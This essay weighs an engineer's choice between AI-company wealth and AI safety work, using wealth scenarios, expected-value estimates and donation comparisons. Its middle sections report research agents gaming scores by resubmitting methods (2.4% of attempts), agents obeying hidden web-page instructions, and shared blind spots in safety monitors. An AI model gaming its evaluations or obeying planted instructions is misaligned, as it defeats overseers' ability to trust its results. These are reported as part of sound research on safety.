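Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimated in 2026 that about 10,000 people who had worked for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia could now retire. Some had gone from less than $150,000 to more than $50 million, according to The American Bazaar. Das gave his estimate in a social media post, and it may be far from the true number. CSET estimates that 519,000 AI developers work in the United States, so even if all 10,000 were among them, they would make up about 2%.

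The largest gains come from shares. Anthropic's 2024 options grew in value far faster than any salary could, and an engineer who joins now has missed that growth. As a result, two equally good engineers hired two years apart can end up with very different amounts of wealth.

Das also wrote that people earning less than $500,000 could work "their whole life and never get there". If "there" means retirement, this seems wrong. Someone who earns $500,000, pays $200,000 in tax and spends $150,000 has $150,000 left to invest each year. After 20 years at 5%, she will have about $5 million, which is enough to retire comfortably, though only a tenth of what a colleague with $50 million has.

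People who use AI in their own businesses have had more modest results. Only a minority in McKinsey's survey reported any extra profit from AI, and most small firms can't build their own models or negotiate special prices. People who sell apps also face more competitors for the same customers. If 30% more apps compete for the same amount of use, the average app gets 23% less use.

Some freelancers have lost work. *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a study by Demirci and colleagues that found 21% fewer job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT came out, and 17% fewer for creating images after image generators did. Maggiulli reports that advertisements for software developers rose by more than 10% over the year to April 2026. Both can be true, since the study covered an earlier period and a company may stop paying freelancers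 for small jobs while it hires staff for large ones. None of these figures measures how much the remaining work pays.

Ordinary investors can gain too, but few own many shares. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. If AI added $10 trillion to the value of those shares, a household in the top 1% would gain about $4 million on average, and one in the poorer half about $1,500. Many in the poorer half have much of their wealth in a house instead, and Trammell and Patel doubt that cheap houses will gain value when robots do the work.

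Most people can't buy shares in a company while it is still private, which is often when it grows fastest. Private firms accounted for 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by 2025, according to Trammell and Patel. Anthropic's listing let the public buy its shares, but only after its early employees and investors had made most of their gains.

### What an extra $1 million would be worth

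The engineer can ask how much an extra $1 million would help her in each future, even though she can't know which one she will live in.

| Future | What the money does for her | What could make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Control of AI is lost | Pays for a better life beforehand | Nobody is left to spend it, or AI systems ignore human property |
| Control is held by a few | Possibly a great deal, if they respect property and give others little | They seize it, or change what counts as wealth |
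| Control and gains are spread | Adds little security, but buys rank and scarce goods | Everyone already has a large income |
| Progress is slow | Provides about $40,000 a year at a 4% return | A market crash or a bad investment |

If people lose control of AI and everyone dies, the rich will die too. An engineer whose main fear is extinction therefore gains nothing from a larger portfolio except what she spends before it happens. This doesn't by itself give a selfish person a reason to work on safety, because one person's work would barely change her own chance of survival.

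If control of AI and the gains from it are widely shared, public payments could cover everything the $1 million was meant to provide. Scott Alexander gives several reasons to expect something like this in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, his reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks governments are fairly likely to tax large fortunes. He argues that voters accept great wealth now partly because they think the economy needs it, and that they may be less generous towards immortal, unemployed plutocrats.

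Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need high rewards to make people work. But they worry that capital can move. If investors put all their new money into a low-tax country, it would hold twice as much of their capital as a high-tax one after about a decade at a 5% annual return, or within a year at a 100% return. Countries would have to agree on a tax, and any that refused might soon outgrow the rest.

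Alexander also points out that very fast growth would make small savings large. If investments grew 1,000-fold in a year and everyone received a public income of $50,000, a person who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later. She would still have far less than the billionaires, but she would hardly be poor. People who expect AI to multiply all wealth therefore have less reason to worry about living comfortably if they miss the boom of the 2020s, as long as they receive some income to invest.

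### Rule by a few

Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He describes rule by a few oligarchs as a narrow range of outcomes between total annihilation and plenty for everyone. He thinks people would be fine even under oligarchs, because Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. Alexander reasons that if Amodei ends up owning galaxies, the worst outcome is that he gives you a moon.

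The joke rests on a calculation that Laine also makes. Once their wealth had doubled 16 times, American billionaires could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 by giving 1% of it to foreigners. That would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months, but about 375 years at ordinary growth of 3% a year. A little generosity is therefore enough only if growth is extremely fast, and people would still depend on the rich to keep giving. Alexander also leaves out the slow future, in which savings may help most.

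An extra $1 million may seem most valuable if the rulers are not generous, but it would help the engineer only if those rulers respected her property. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, sees a contradiction in predicting both all-powerful AI and stable property law, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. *Keeping capital is the challenge* warns that people could completely lose control of their investments even if AI never tries to harm them. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's article expects AI systems to end up owning most capital, because they would be better than people at choosing new assets in a fast transition.

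The end of Roman rule in western Europe is a possible precedent for rich people losing power despite their wealth. Rich senators took over much of the land of small farmers, and later emperors barred many tenants from leaving the land they worked. The senators had come close to creating a permanent underclass, but they depended on soldiers they did not control, and by the eighth century a new military elite ruled in their place. If a small group took control of AI, it might see other rich people as rivals. Wealth could then make a person less safe. The Roman general Sulla, for example, had wealthy opponents killed and took their estates.

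The comparison has several weaknesses as advice to the engineer. The senators' decline took centuries, during which many generations lived and died rich, and she needs her money to last perhaps 50 years. Some of the old families joined the new elite, and the farmers who lost their land were hardly safer than the people who took it. To show that wealth doesn't protect anyone, a historian would have to compare rich and poor people in the same upheaval. Sulla's victims were also political opponents. Millions of Americans have $1 million, so a new ruler looking for rivals would probably target other people before her.

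Rome does show that wealth depends on whoever enforces the law. A ruler who cancelled all shares in AI companies would wipe out the engineer's too, even if he had nothing against her. She could spread her money across different kinds of assets and countries, but that protects her better against the failure of one company or government than against the end of property rights everywhere.

Citizenship may protect a person more than $1 million would. Anton Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) that Americans have some protection because their government can tax or even take over the leading AI companies. Most countries have no such companies to tax. He thinks the staff of AI companies, who worry most about falling into the underclass, are the least at risk of it. If he is right, shares in American AI companies could matter more to an engineer in Portugal than to one in California,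 because the Portuguese government has no comparable revenue to share.

### Saving without a theory of AGI

Savings are most dependable if AI progress is slow, or if it is fast enough to destroy particular jobs but leaves laws and markets in place. If the engineer loses her job to AI at 45 and spends $60,000 a year, $300,000 in savings gives her five years to retrain or wait for government help. Hazra and colleagues expect people to save more as a precaution when their jobs are less secure, especially if their work is easier to automate.

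The same reserve would help if she fell ill, had a bad manager or wanted to look after a parent, so she has reason to want it whatever she believes about AGI. She also doesn't have to become one of Das's 10,000 to build it, since an ordinary developer who saves $30,000 a year has $300,000 after ten years, even without any investment return. This makes the case for ordinary saving much stronger than the case for taking whichever job pays the most.

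Her forecast still affects how much more money she should want. If she gives slow progress a 50% chance, she should expect at least a 50% chance that an extra $1 million will have its usual value. If she gives slow progress only a 5% chance and considers extinction or shared plenty far more likely than anything else, she should expect the money to add little to her security. People who are sure that AI will soon transform everything therefore have less reason than others to save for their own comfort, unless they also think that a few people will take control and respect existing wealth.

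Alexander's investment advice in his reply to Laine is also conventional. He prefers shares to bonds, since shares can grow with the economy while a bond pays a fixed sum. He doesn't think AI companies are obviously better investments than other companies, because IBM's shareholders were not the main winners from computers, nor Yahoo's from the internet. He suggests index funds, which hold a small piece of many companies. AI shares might still suit the engineer as insurance, because they could rise in a future where she loses her job. But if she owns shares in her employer and it fails, she could lose both her job and the money she invested.

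### Security and rank

Each extra dollar adds less security than the last. If every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing, gaining $1 million does about 25 times as much for someone who has $100,000 (about 3.5 doublings) as for someone who has $10 million (about 0.14 doublings). Someone who wants security can therefore stop pursuing more money at some point and choose work for other reasons.

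Rank has no such stopping point, because it depends on what other people have. If the engineer reaches $5 million and her former colleagues reach $50 million, she has secured her retirement but fallen behind. A commenter on Laine's essay similarly distinguished material needs, which a very rich society would probably meet, from preferences for ever more power or resources, such as a wish to own galaxies. Trammell and Patel address their advice to people who care about their place in the distribution rather than their absolute budget.

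The two motives also call for different investments. Suppose she has $1 million and can invest all of it in a company that has a 1% chance of making her $200 million and will otherwise fail. The expected value is $2 million, twice what she has. She may reasonably accept if she wants to join the very rich, but she should refuse if she wants to be safe, because she would have a 99% chance of ending up with nothing. People who say they fear falling into the underclass but follow Trammell and Patel's advice are making themselves more likely to end up poor.

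Alexander is dismissive of the wish for rank. He imagines superhuman historians looking back on someone who spent these years selling business software and ended up with a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's. A person may still care about rank, and in a society where a few hold power, rank could decide whose interests count. But $1 million would help her very little there, because it is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value when the company went public, and under the last-chance argument that proportion would not improve.

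Laine accepts that the next two to ten years matter more than usual for personal finances, but he wrote that he would be sad if his essay led anyone to take a job in quantitative finance. If AI is about to end human ambition, he thinks people should use the time left to attempt something important. Alexander argues similarly that the last chance to get rich must also be the last chance to change the world, because anyone who could change it could find someone to pay her to do it, or not to. He overlooks the free-rider problem. A researcher who makes AI safer for 8 billion people may find that none of them will pay her, so she could still be able to change the world after she has lost the chance to get rich.

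## What one more person adds to AI safety

The software engineer can estimate what a year in the safety job would add by starting with the effect of the whole field and working down to her own share:

value of a year's work = V × risk × share removed ÷ person-years × marginal factor × counterfactual factor − harm

V is the value of all the lives at stake, which is $3,400 trillion for 340 million Americans at $10 million each. The share removed is the fraction of the risk that everyone's safety work removes, and dividing it by the number of person-years of that work gives the effect of an average year. The marginal factor adjusts for the possibility that one more year does less than the average one. The counterfactual factor is the chance that the work would not have happened without her. Any harm the work does must be subtracted from the total.

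### Two illustrations

The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts. Both cases assume 2,000 specialists working for ten years (20,000 person-years), and neither subtracts any harm.

| Input | Hopeful case | Sceptical case | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| Share the whole field removes | A tenth | A hundredth | 10 times |
| Person-years of work | 20,000 | 20,000 | None |
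| Marginal factor | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| Counterfactual factor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 times |
| Value of one more year | $8.5 million | $17,000 | 500 times |

In the hopeful case, the field lowers a 1% risk to 0.9%, a reduction of 1 in 1,000. An average year of work lowers the risk by 1 in 20 million, and one additional year lowers it by 1 in 200 million. Half of that additional reduction would have happened without the engineer, so her year lowers the risk by 1 in 400 million, which is worth $8.5 million. If her job costs $250,000 a year, the country gets back $34 for every dollar it spends, compared with 7 cents in the sceptical case.

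Forecasts of the risk differ by more than the tenfold range assumed here, and nobody has measured what share of it the field can remove. The engineer can learn the most about the counterfactual factor, because it depends on which job she takes.

A simple model of diminishing returns supports the marginal factor of 0.1. Suppose each doubling of the total work removes the same share of the risk, so that going from 10,000 person-years to 20,000 achieves as much as going from one to two. One more year is then worth 1/ln(N) of the average year, where N is the total number of person-years. For 20,000 person-years, this is 1/9.9, or about a tenth.

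The answer also depends on what the person would do instead. In the hopeful case, a year's work saves 20 lives on average, counting all 8 billion people alive. A donor could save as many by giving about $100,000 to the best global health charities, at $5,000 a life.

### Two forum estimates and a forerunner

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) filled in a similar formula for a real career. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between safety research and starting a business to fund donations.

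Hazem's calculation uses a 0.75% risk of an AI catastrophe and assumes that every doubling of safety research removes 5% of that risk. Someone who graduates in May 2029 would have 3.6 years to work before artificial general intelligence, assumed to arrive in about 2033, and Hazem counts no contribution after that. Because beginners produce less than experienced researchers, Hazem uses data on Norwegian academics to count the 3.6 years as 1.7 years of average work, out of about 15,000 for the whole field. Hazem also guesses that only 30% of this work would not have been done otherwise.

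About 90 billion people are at stake. Hazem assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives an average of 50 more generations, or 165 billion future people. The total includes the 8 billion people alive today but only half of the future people, because a catastrophe has a 50% chance of being permanent.

Multiplying these inputs gives about 1,700 lives saved, worth $6.6 million at $4,000 a life, a figure Hazem takes from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Hazem's spreadsheet gives $13.6 million, so at least one of its steps must be different. Under these forecasts, a donation does only 74% as much good as usual, mainly because AI might soon end poverty anyway. Hazem therefore calculates that a donor would have to give $18.4 million to do as much good as this person, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years.

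Changing two of Hazem's inputs is enough to reject the conclusion, although Hazem calls the inputs very conservative and thinks a person would have to reject many of them at once. First, counting only people alive now cuts $5.1 million to about $450,000. The second input is that each doubling removes 5% of the risk. If that had been true since the first year of safety research, 15,000 person-years would remove about half of the risk. In the hopeful illustration, the field removes only a tenth, or about 0.7% per doubling. At that rate, the $450,000 becomes about $63,000, which some software engineers could afford to give.

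The 0.75% was also wrong. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, but on 18 May a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 forecast was 25%. The date given for the group's forecast of artificial general intelligence was also off by three years. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, couldn't say where the 0.75% had come from, and now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% would raise the result from $5 million to about $170 million a year if nothing else changed. The member thought the correction strengthened the case for safety work, and in a narrow sense it did. But an input that was too low by a factor of 33 had gone uncorrected for 40 days, probably because readers had nothing to check the result against, and $5 million seemed as plausible as $170 million.

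Hazem found only one earlier estimate, which Jordan Taylor made in 2022. It is more optimistic because it counts many more future people. Taylor compared several combinations of opinions and concluded that safety work looks unimportant only to people who are confident of several things at once, for example that the field will have plenty of staff, that it will probably fail, and that humanity will die out soon anyway.

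Taylor first divided the field's whole effect by the number of researchers, which gives the average contribution. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success of 1,000, and suggested that doubling the effort might remove 5 to 10% of the risk. Taylor then added a correction for diminishing returns. Hazem's 5% comes from that commenter, who had suggested the figure in passing four years earlier. It was the input Hazem felt least confident about.

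*Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* gives a deliberately low estimate of one life saved per year of work, slightly worse than donating £3,000 a year to charity, and a best guess of one life for every five minutes of work. The two differ by a factor of about 25,000, which combines a factor of 250 from views about how likely the field is to succeed and how much risk it would then remove, 16 from the number of person-years, and 6 from the number of years of life at stake. Both figures are averages rather than marginal estimates, and neither allows for the chance that someone else would have done the work. Applying the marginal and counterfactual factors from the hopeful case reduces the low estimate to one life for every 20 years of work.

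### Whether someone else would have done it

Most researchers now enter the field through fellowships, where they train under a mentor for a few months. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but fellowships together expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, according to an unpublished count from that spring. At the growth rates estimated in 2025, the field would have added about 300 people in a year. Some graduates return to university or take jobs that the estimate misses, and people who leave the field make room for others. Even so, there seem to be several trained people for each new junior research post.

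If the number of posts is fixed, the engineer adds less than her own output. Suppose she takes a post at one organisation, and the runner-up takes a post at another, displacing someone else. This continues until someone leaves the field, and the engineer's contribution is roughly the difference between her work and the work that person would have done. The difference may be small. Reviewers at the largest programmes have thousands of applications to read, and even the best assessments predict later performance only moderately well, so many of the people they reject are probably as good as some they accept.

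Hazem argues that a newcomer is not fully replaceable, citing figures from MATS, one of the best-known fellowships. Applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people doing safety research grows 1.25-fold. These figures could equally support the opposite conclusion, because if both rates continue, the number of applicants per researcher doubles in two years, which makes anyone whose skills are common easier to replace.

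Other posts stay empty for long periods. Organisations struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise juniors, people who understand both the technology and how governments work, and experienced heads of operations. Only about 30 to 60 people decide which safety projects receive grants, and they hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An operations job may attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom can do it, so a low acceptance rate is a poor guide to how replaceable a hire is. If none of a job's 400 applicants is suitable, a suitable person who then applies displaces nobody, and her counterfactual factor is close to 1 for as long as the post would have stayed empty.

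A good manager can add more than one person's work. If she makes ten researchers 20% more productive, she adds as much as two more researchers would, and she doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher herself.

Most of the evidence on shortages comes from a few organisations that train people or fund projects, which have reasons to want more applicants. There is little recent public information about hiring for policy work. The shortage of computer security skills is somewhat better supported, because nearly half of the AI-company vacancies on one widely used job board for this kind of work listed them. If our engineer has spent years protecting a company's servers, she may be much harder to replace in a security job than as a junior researcher, even if the research interests her more.

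### When machines do the research

An AI safety job may be hard to fill today and unnecessary in two years. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do a common kind of safety research at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents had to find a way to train a language model to stop a particular misbehavior, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistakes or obeying a disguised harmful request. For each of ten such failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. They could also see one another's results.

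The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared in a test the agents had never seen and in larger models. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. The model cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

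Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the winning agent method had the highest of about 150 scores, some of which were high by luck. A more worrying result for junior researchers is that 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. The counterfactual factor is now much lower for someone whose main skill is thinking of training methods for failures that are already easy to measure, because a company can get similar methods from agents in a few days.

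However, the agents needed a score to improve, and people had to notice failures, decide which ones mattered and choose how to measure them. Chen did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme and, with two colleagues, directed agents that tried 1,601 methods, far more than three people could have tested by hand. Automation therefore seems to have made their time more valuable.

Human checking could become more valuable across AI safety research if AI makes proposals easy to produce while checking them still takes a lot of work. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues estimated how poorly extra code makes up for a shortage of human effort at later stages. If research proposals and checking combine in the same way and start out equally important, doubling the supply of proposals would make an extra hour of checking about 2.2 times as valuable and an extra proposal about 87% less valuable.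 Nobody has measured this for safety research, and human checkers would lose the benefit if machines could check as well as they propose.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that some checking will be hard to hand over to AI. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it shows. Training also rewards AI agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

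Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose each of three tests fails to detect a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases, but if the errors all come from the same blind spot, they will miss it once in ten. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share blind spots. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. But another AI model did the searching, and it may have missed some of the same tricks that the agents missed in their own work.

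People are not reliable judges of this kind of research either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human reviewer as fast becoming the weak link in the process, because AI output is getting longer and more complex while human attention is not growing. Adding ten more tired reviewers may therefore help little, and a new person is valuable if they notice a problem that the others all miss.

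Companies may also respond to the bottleneck by checking less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues also studied leading open-source AI projects and found more code but fewer review comments per line. They propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without help from AI, and that work on it stop if they can't. They know of no published assurance scheme for the most advanced AI that requires this. Until companies or governments adopt such a rule, a shortage of understanding won't necessarily lead to jobs for people who could supply it.

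Training also takes time. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. A beginner who lets AI do her early research might never develop the judgement that would make her useful later. Early automation could also cut her career short. In Hazem's example, losing the last 1.5 of the 3.6 years would reduce a graduate's total contribution by about 60%, because the final years are the most productive. An experienced person who can start now would lose much less.

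### When safety work does harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on Hazem's post that the hard part is making the effect positive at all. He thinks that worthless research does damage by distracting people from better work, and that researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope. Michael Dickens, another commenter, believes that much past safety research was harmful because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development.

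One of the ten failures in Anthropic's study shows how safety work could also speed up AI. An AI agent that reads a web page may obey instructions that a criminal has hidden there. Preventing this protects the agent's user, but it also makes a bank more willing to buy agents, which gives the seller more money to build stronger ones. In the hopeful illustration, all 20,000 person-years of safety work lower the risk from 1% to 0.9%. If that work also brought powerful AI forward by a year, and the lost year of preparation raised the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be gone.

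Companies would probably have solved the problem of hidden instructions anyway, because their customers were asking for it. That reduces the harm a researcher does by making agents easier to sell, but it equally reduces the benefit of making them safer. A better defense is that the objection applies to some work much more than to other work. An outside tester who finds a reason to delay a model doesn't help the company sell it. Dickens would have preferred more theoretical research, which is harder to turn into a product, though Robin Hanson's doubts about studying systems that don't exist yet apply to some of it.

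Publicity about AI risk can also backfire. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also writes about AI, has suggested that one of the largest effects of early warnings about existential risk was to help bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. Sam Altman did present OpenAI in 2015 as a venture for safety research. Nobody knows how AI would have developed without those warnings, and other people might have founded similar companies a little later. But the example is a reason not to assume that drawing attention to a danger always reduces it.

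A safety team may also reassure the public more than its work justifies. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a persuasive but mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back. This could happen even if every researcher was honest and competent.

Hazem hadn't considered harm and suggested assuming a 10% chance of harm as large as the possible benefit, which would lower the value of a year's work by only a fifth. Another commenter, Mo Putera, pointed to a model by the research group Rethink Priorities in which a small safety project has a 96.4% chance of making no difference. If it does make a difference, the effect has a 70% chance of being good. If good and bad effects are equally large, 60% of the value disappears. If the bad effects are more than 2.3 times as large, the project does more harm than good on average.

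None of these percentages comes from a record of past projects. Such a record would be hard to compile because people in the field disagree about whose work has been harmful. In a discussion of *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research*, the post's writer expects that some people's work does more harm than good but notes that everyone names different people. Dickens advises against starting a safety career without a theory of why earlier work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. The engineer could begin by asking a prospective employer to say who uses its results and whether those results have ever caused anyone to delay or change a release.

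### Very small probabilities

The engineer's reduction of 1 in 400 million is too small to observe, mainly because she shares the achievement with many others. It still matters, just as a vote or a bridge worker's labor contributes to a large result but rarely decides it. In the hopeful case, the whole field lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000, and governments often act on risks of that size.

Errors in the formula's inputs multiply. Besides the value of the lives, the formula has five uncertain inputs. If each is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. If all five errors push the result in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 243.

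Averaging over the possibilities doesn't solve this. Suppose the engineer gives the sceptical case a 90% chance and the hopeful case 10%. The expected value of a year's work is then about $865,000, and 98% of it comes from the case she considers unlikely. Now suppose she moves 10 percentage points from the sceptical case to a third, in which her work does $8.5 million of harm. The expected value falls to under $14,000. After this small change in her view, a job that seemed worth more than three times its $250,000 cost seems worth only about 5% of it.

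Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises you an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. However unlikely you think he is to keep his word, he can promise a reward large enough to make the trade look worthwhile. Estimates that count trillions of future people have the same problem, because a large enough population can outweigh almost any doubt about whether the work will succeed. The illustrations above are less vulnerable because they count only Americans alive today, but their results still depend on small numbers that nobody can test.

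*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that we don't know how effective AI safety work is, so people early in their careers should consider diversifying, for example by earning to give. A community can do this more easily than one person, who usually has one job at a time, but the engineer can favor work that would be useful under several assumptions. Better security at an AI company, for example, would have some value even if the existential risk turned out to be close to zero, because it protects customers this year and makes it harder for criminals to steal a model. It may also help contain a system that tries to escape.

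### Finding out whether the choice was wrong

The formula gives the value of an average newcomer, and the engineer may be well above or below that. A few researchers probably produce much of the useful work in any field. Before she starts, she has little idea whether she will be one of them, so the average is a reasonable first guess, though she should know more after six months.

A rejection is weak evidence that she is unsuited to the work. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance of being good at it, and each fellowship accepts 10% of suitable applicants and 1% of unsuitable ones. One rejection lowers her estimate only to 48%, and five lower it to 38% if the programmes decide independently. One acceptance would raise it from 50% to 91%. She should therefore expect several rejections before she can conclude much, but if her plan depends on winning a place, she also needs savings and a date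 on which she will stop.

A cybersecurity worker quit in 2022 to spend a year retraining as a safety researcher with the help of a grant. ChatGPT appeared soon afterwards, and many more people began applying for the same jobs. The former cybersecurity worker later described being rejected by organisations that had received 400 to 700 applications for each post, but also reaching final interviews at large AI companies, and could not tell whether it still made sense to keep trying. Several readers replied that the field needed people who understood cybersecurity, so staying in that career may have been the better route into safety work.

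Doing the work gives better feedback than applying does. The engineer could spend some evenings reproducing a published result, then ask a researcher who knows the subject what is wrong with her attempt. If she needs less help with the next one, or if somebody starts using her code, she has some evidence of fit. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so she could also test her own ideas on the same failures. But AI agents can already do tasks with quick, clear scores cheaply. To test her judgement, she could instead write down which new findings she expects to hold up, and why, before other researchers try to repeat them.

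Feedback like this can show her whether she is good at the work, but not whether the work reduces the risk. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, which tlevin wrote in June 2022, urged more young people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to try technical safety research. By May 2023, tlevin thought most of them should try policy work instead, unless they had exceptional research talent or a very strong fit for something else, because technical research seemed harder than expected and policy more promising. Someone who had followed the original advice could have been making excellent progress in her research while the case for choosing it weakened.

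The engineer can prepare for both kinds of mistake by deciding beforehand what would make her leave. If nobody more experienced has found her work useful after a year, she probably has the wrong job. If her employer's findings never change what any company or government does, the job may be wrong even though she is good at it. Her engineering skills will still be worth something if she goes back, but the shares she turned down may cost far more by then.

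## Earning from AI and supporting safety at the same time

The software engineer may not have to choose between the shares and the safety job. She could earn a high salary and donate part of it, invest in AI companies and give away the gains, do safety work inside an AI company, or start a business that sells AI safety tools or services.

### What a donation buys

If the engineer can donate $150,000 a year and a safety post costs $200,000 a year, her money pays for 0.75 of the post. She should donate if the work she funds exceeds what she would add by doing safety work herself:

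donation ÷ cost of a post × chance that the money leads to extra work > her counterfactual contribution

Her donation and her own work are both measured in years of work by the person her money would fund. If the money is certain to lead to extra work, donating is better whenever she would add less than 0.75 years herself. If she would displace a runner-up who is 90% as good, she would add only about 0.1 years, and her donation would add 7.5 times as much. But if she is as good as the person she would fund, and her post would otherwise stay empty, she would add a full year, so taking the job is better.

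The result also changes if good candidates are scarcer than money. An organisation that can afford ten researchers but has found only eight good ones can't use another $150,000 to hire anyone. If her donation has a one-in-five chance of leading to an extra hire, it is worth only 0.15 of a year's work. Donors can be replaceable too. If a foundation would have paid for the post anyway, her gift only frees the foundation's money for its next choice.

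The forum post *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?* describes the real case of a military officer choosing between a trading job at £250,000 a year and managing operations for a charity. One commenter calculated that the trading job would leave him about £110,000 a year after tax and £45,000 of living costs. Another pointed out that British donors can deduct donations from their taxable income, so he could donate £185,000 a year. If a position costs £150,000 a year, the deduction raises the number he can fund from 0.73 to 1.23.

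A third commenter advised him to take the trading job because whoever got it instead would probably donate very little. The officer replied that people he knew said the charities lacked good managers and were already spending heavily to find them. If those people were right, his £185,000 might not buy the work he could have done himself.

People may also give less than they intended. One commenter had seen many high earners who planned to donate but gave little, particularly to AI safety. If the engineer has a 40% chance of losing interest once she gets used to the salary, her expected contribution falls from 0.75 to 0.45. She also has to subtract any harm her job does, which could be large if she earns the money by making AI more capable.

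### Whether money or people are scarcer

Anthropic's listing has created some very large potential donors. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matching gifts could add $53 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

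| Donor | Amount | Limits on what reaches safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion pledged | They can choose other causes |
| Anthropic's staff, with company match | About $76 billion | Most can't yet sell or give away the bulk of their shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | Its first $200 million is for studying AI's effect on workers |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | It also funds medical research and other causes |
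| Coefficient Giving | Over $8 billion directed since 2014 | It also funds global health and animal welfare |

Some of these amounts may overlap, and most will rise or fall with the price of AI shares.

So far the new donors have paid out little compared with what they own. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its assets. It then approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Only some of this is for AI safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that even the foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers natural disease outbreaks as well as the safety of AI models.

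Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they must set the number, price and date of any sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. KSL reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI's staff can't yet sell their shares on a public market. The company postponed its listing, which investors expect in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

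Even a small part of this money would be a lot for the safety field. A tenth of the $23 billion, spread over ten years, would provide $230 million a year, enough to pay 920 specialists $250,000 each. The field had about 1,100 people in 2025 and seemed to be adding roughly 300 a year. The engineer's $150,000 would be about 1/1,500 of that $230 million.

The supply of experienced people can't grow as quickly. Safety organisations already struggle to fill senior posts, and they compete with AI companies for the same people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 500 open posts in August, including 47 in security. If competition raised the cost of a post from $200,000 to $300,000, the engineer's donation would pay for only half the post.

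Nobody has directly measured whether AI safety is shorter of people or money, but at established safety organisations experienced people are probably already scarcer. The difference should grow once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares and donate the proceeds. An engineer with rare skills should therefore lean towards working on safety herself. One who could only compete for a junior post may still do more by donating, if she can find an organisation that lacks money.

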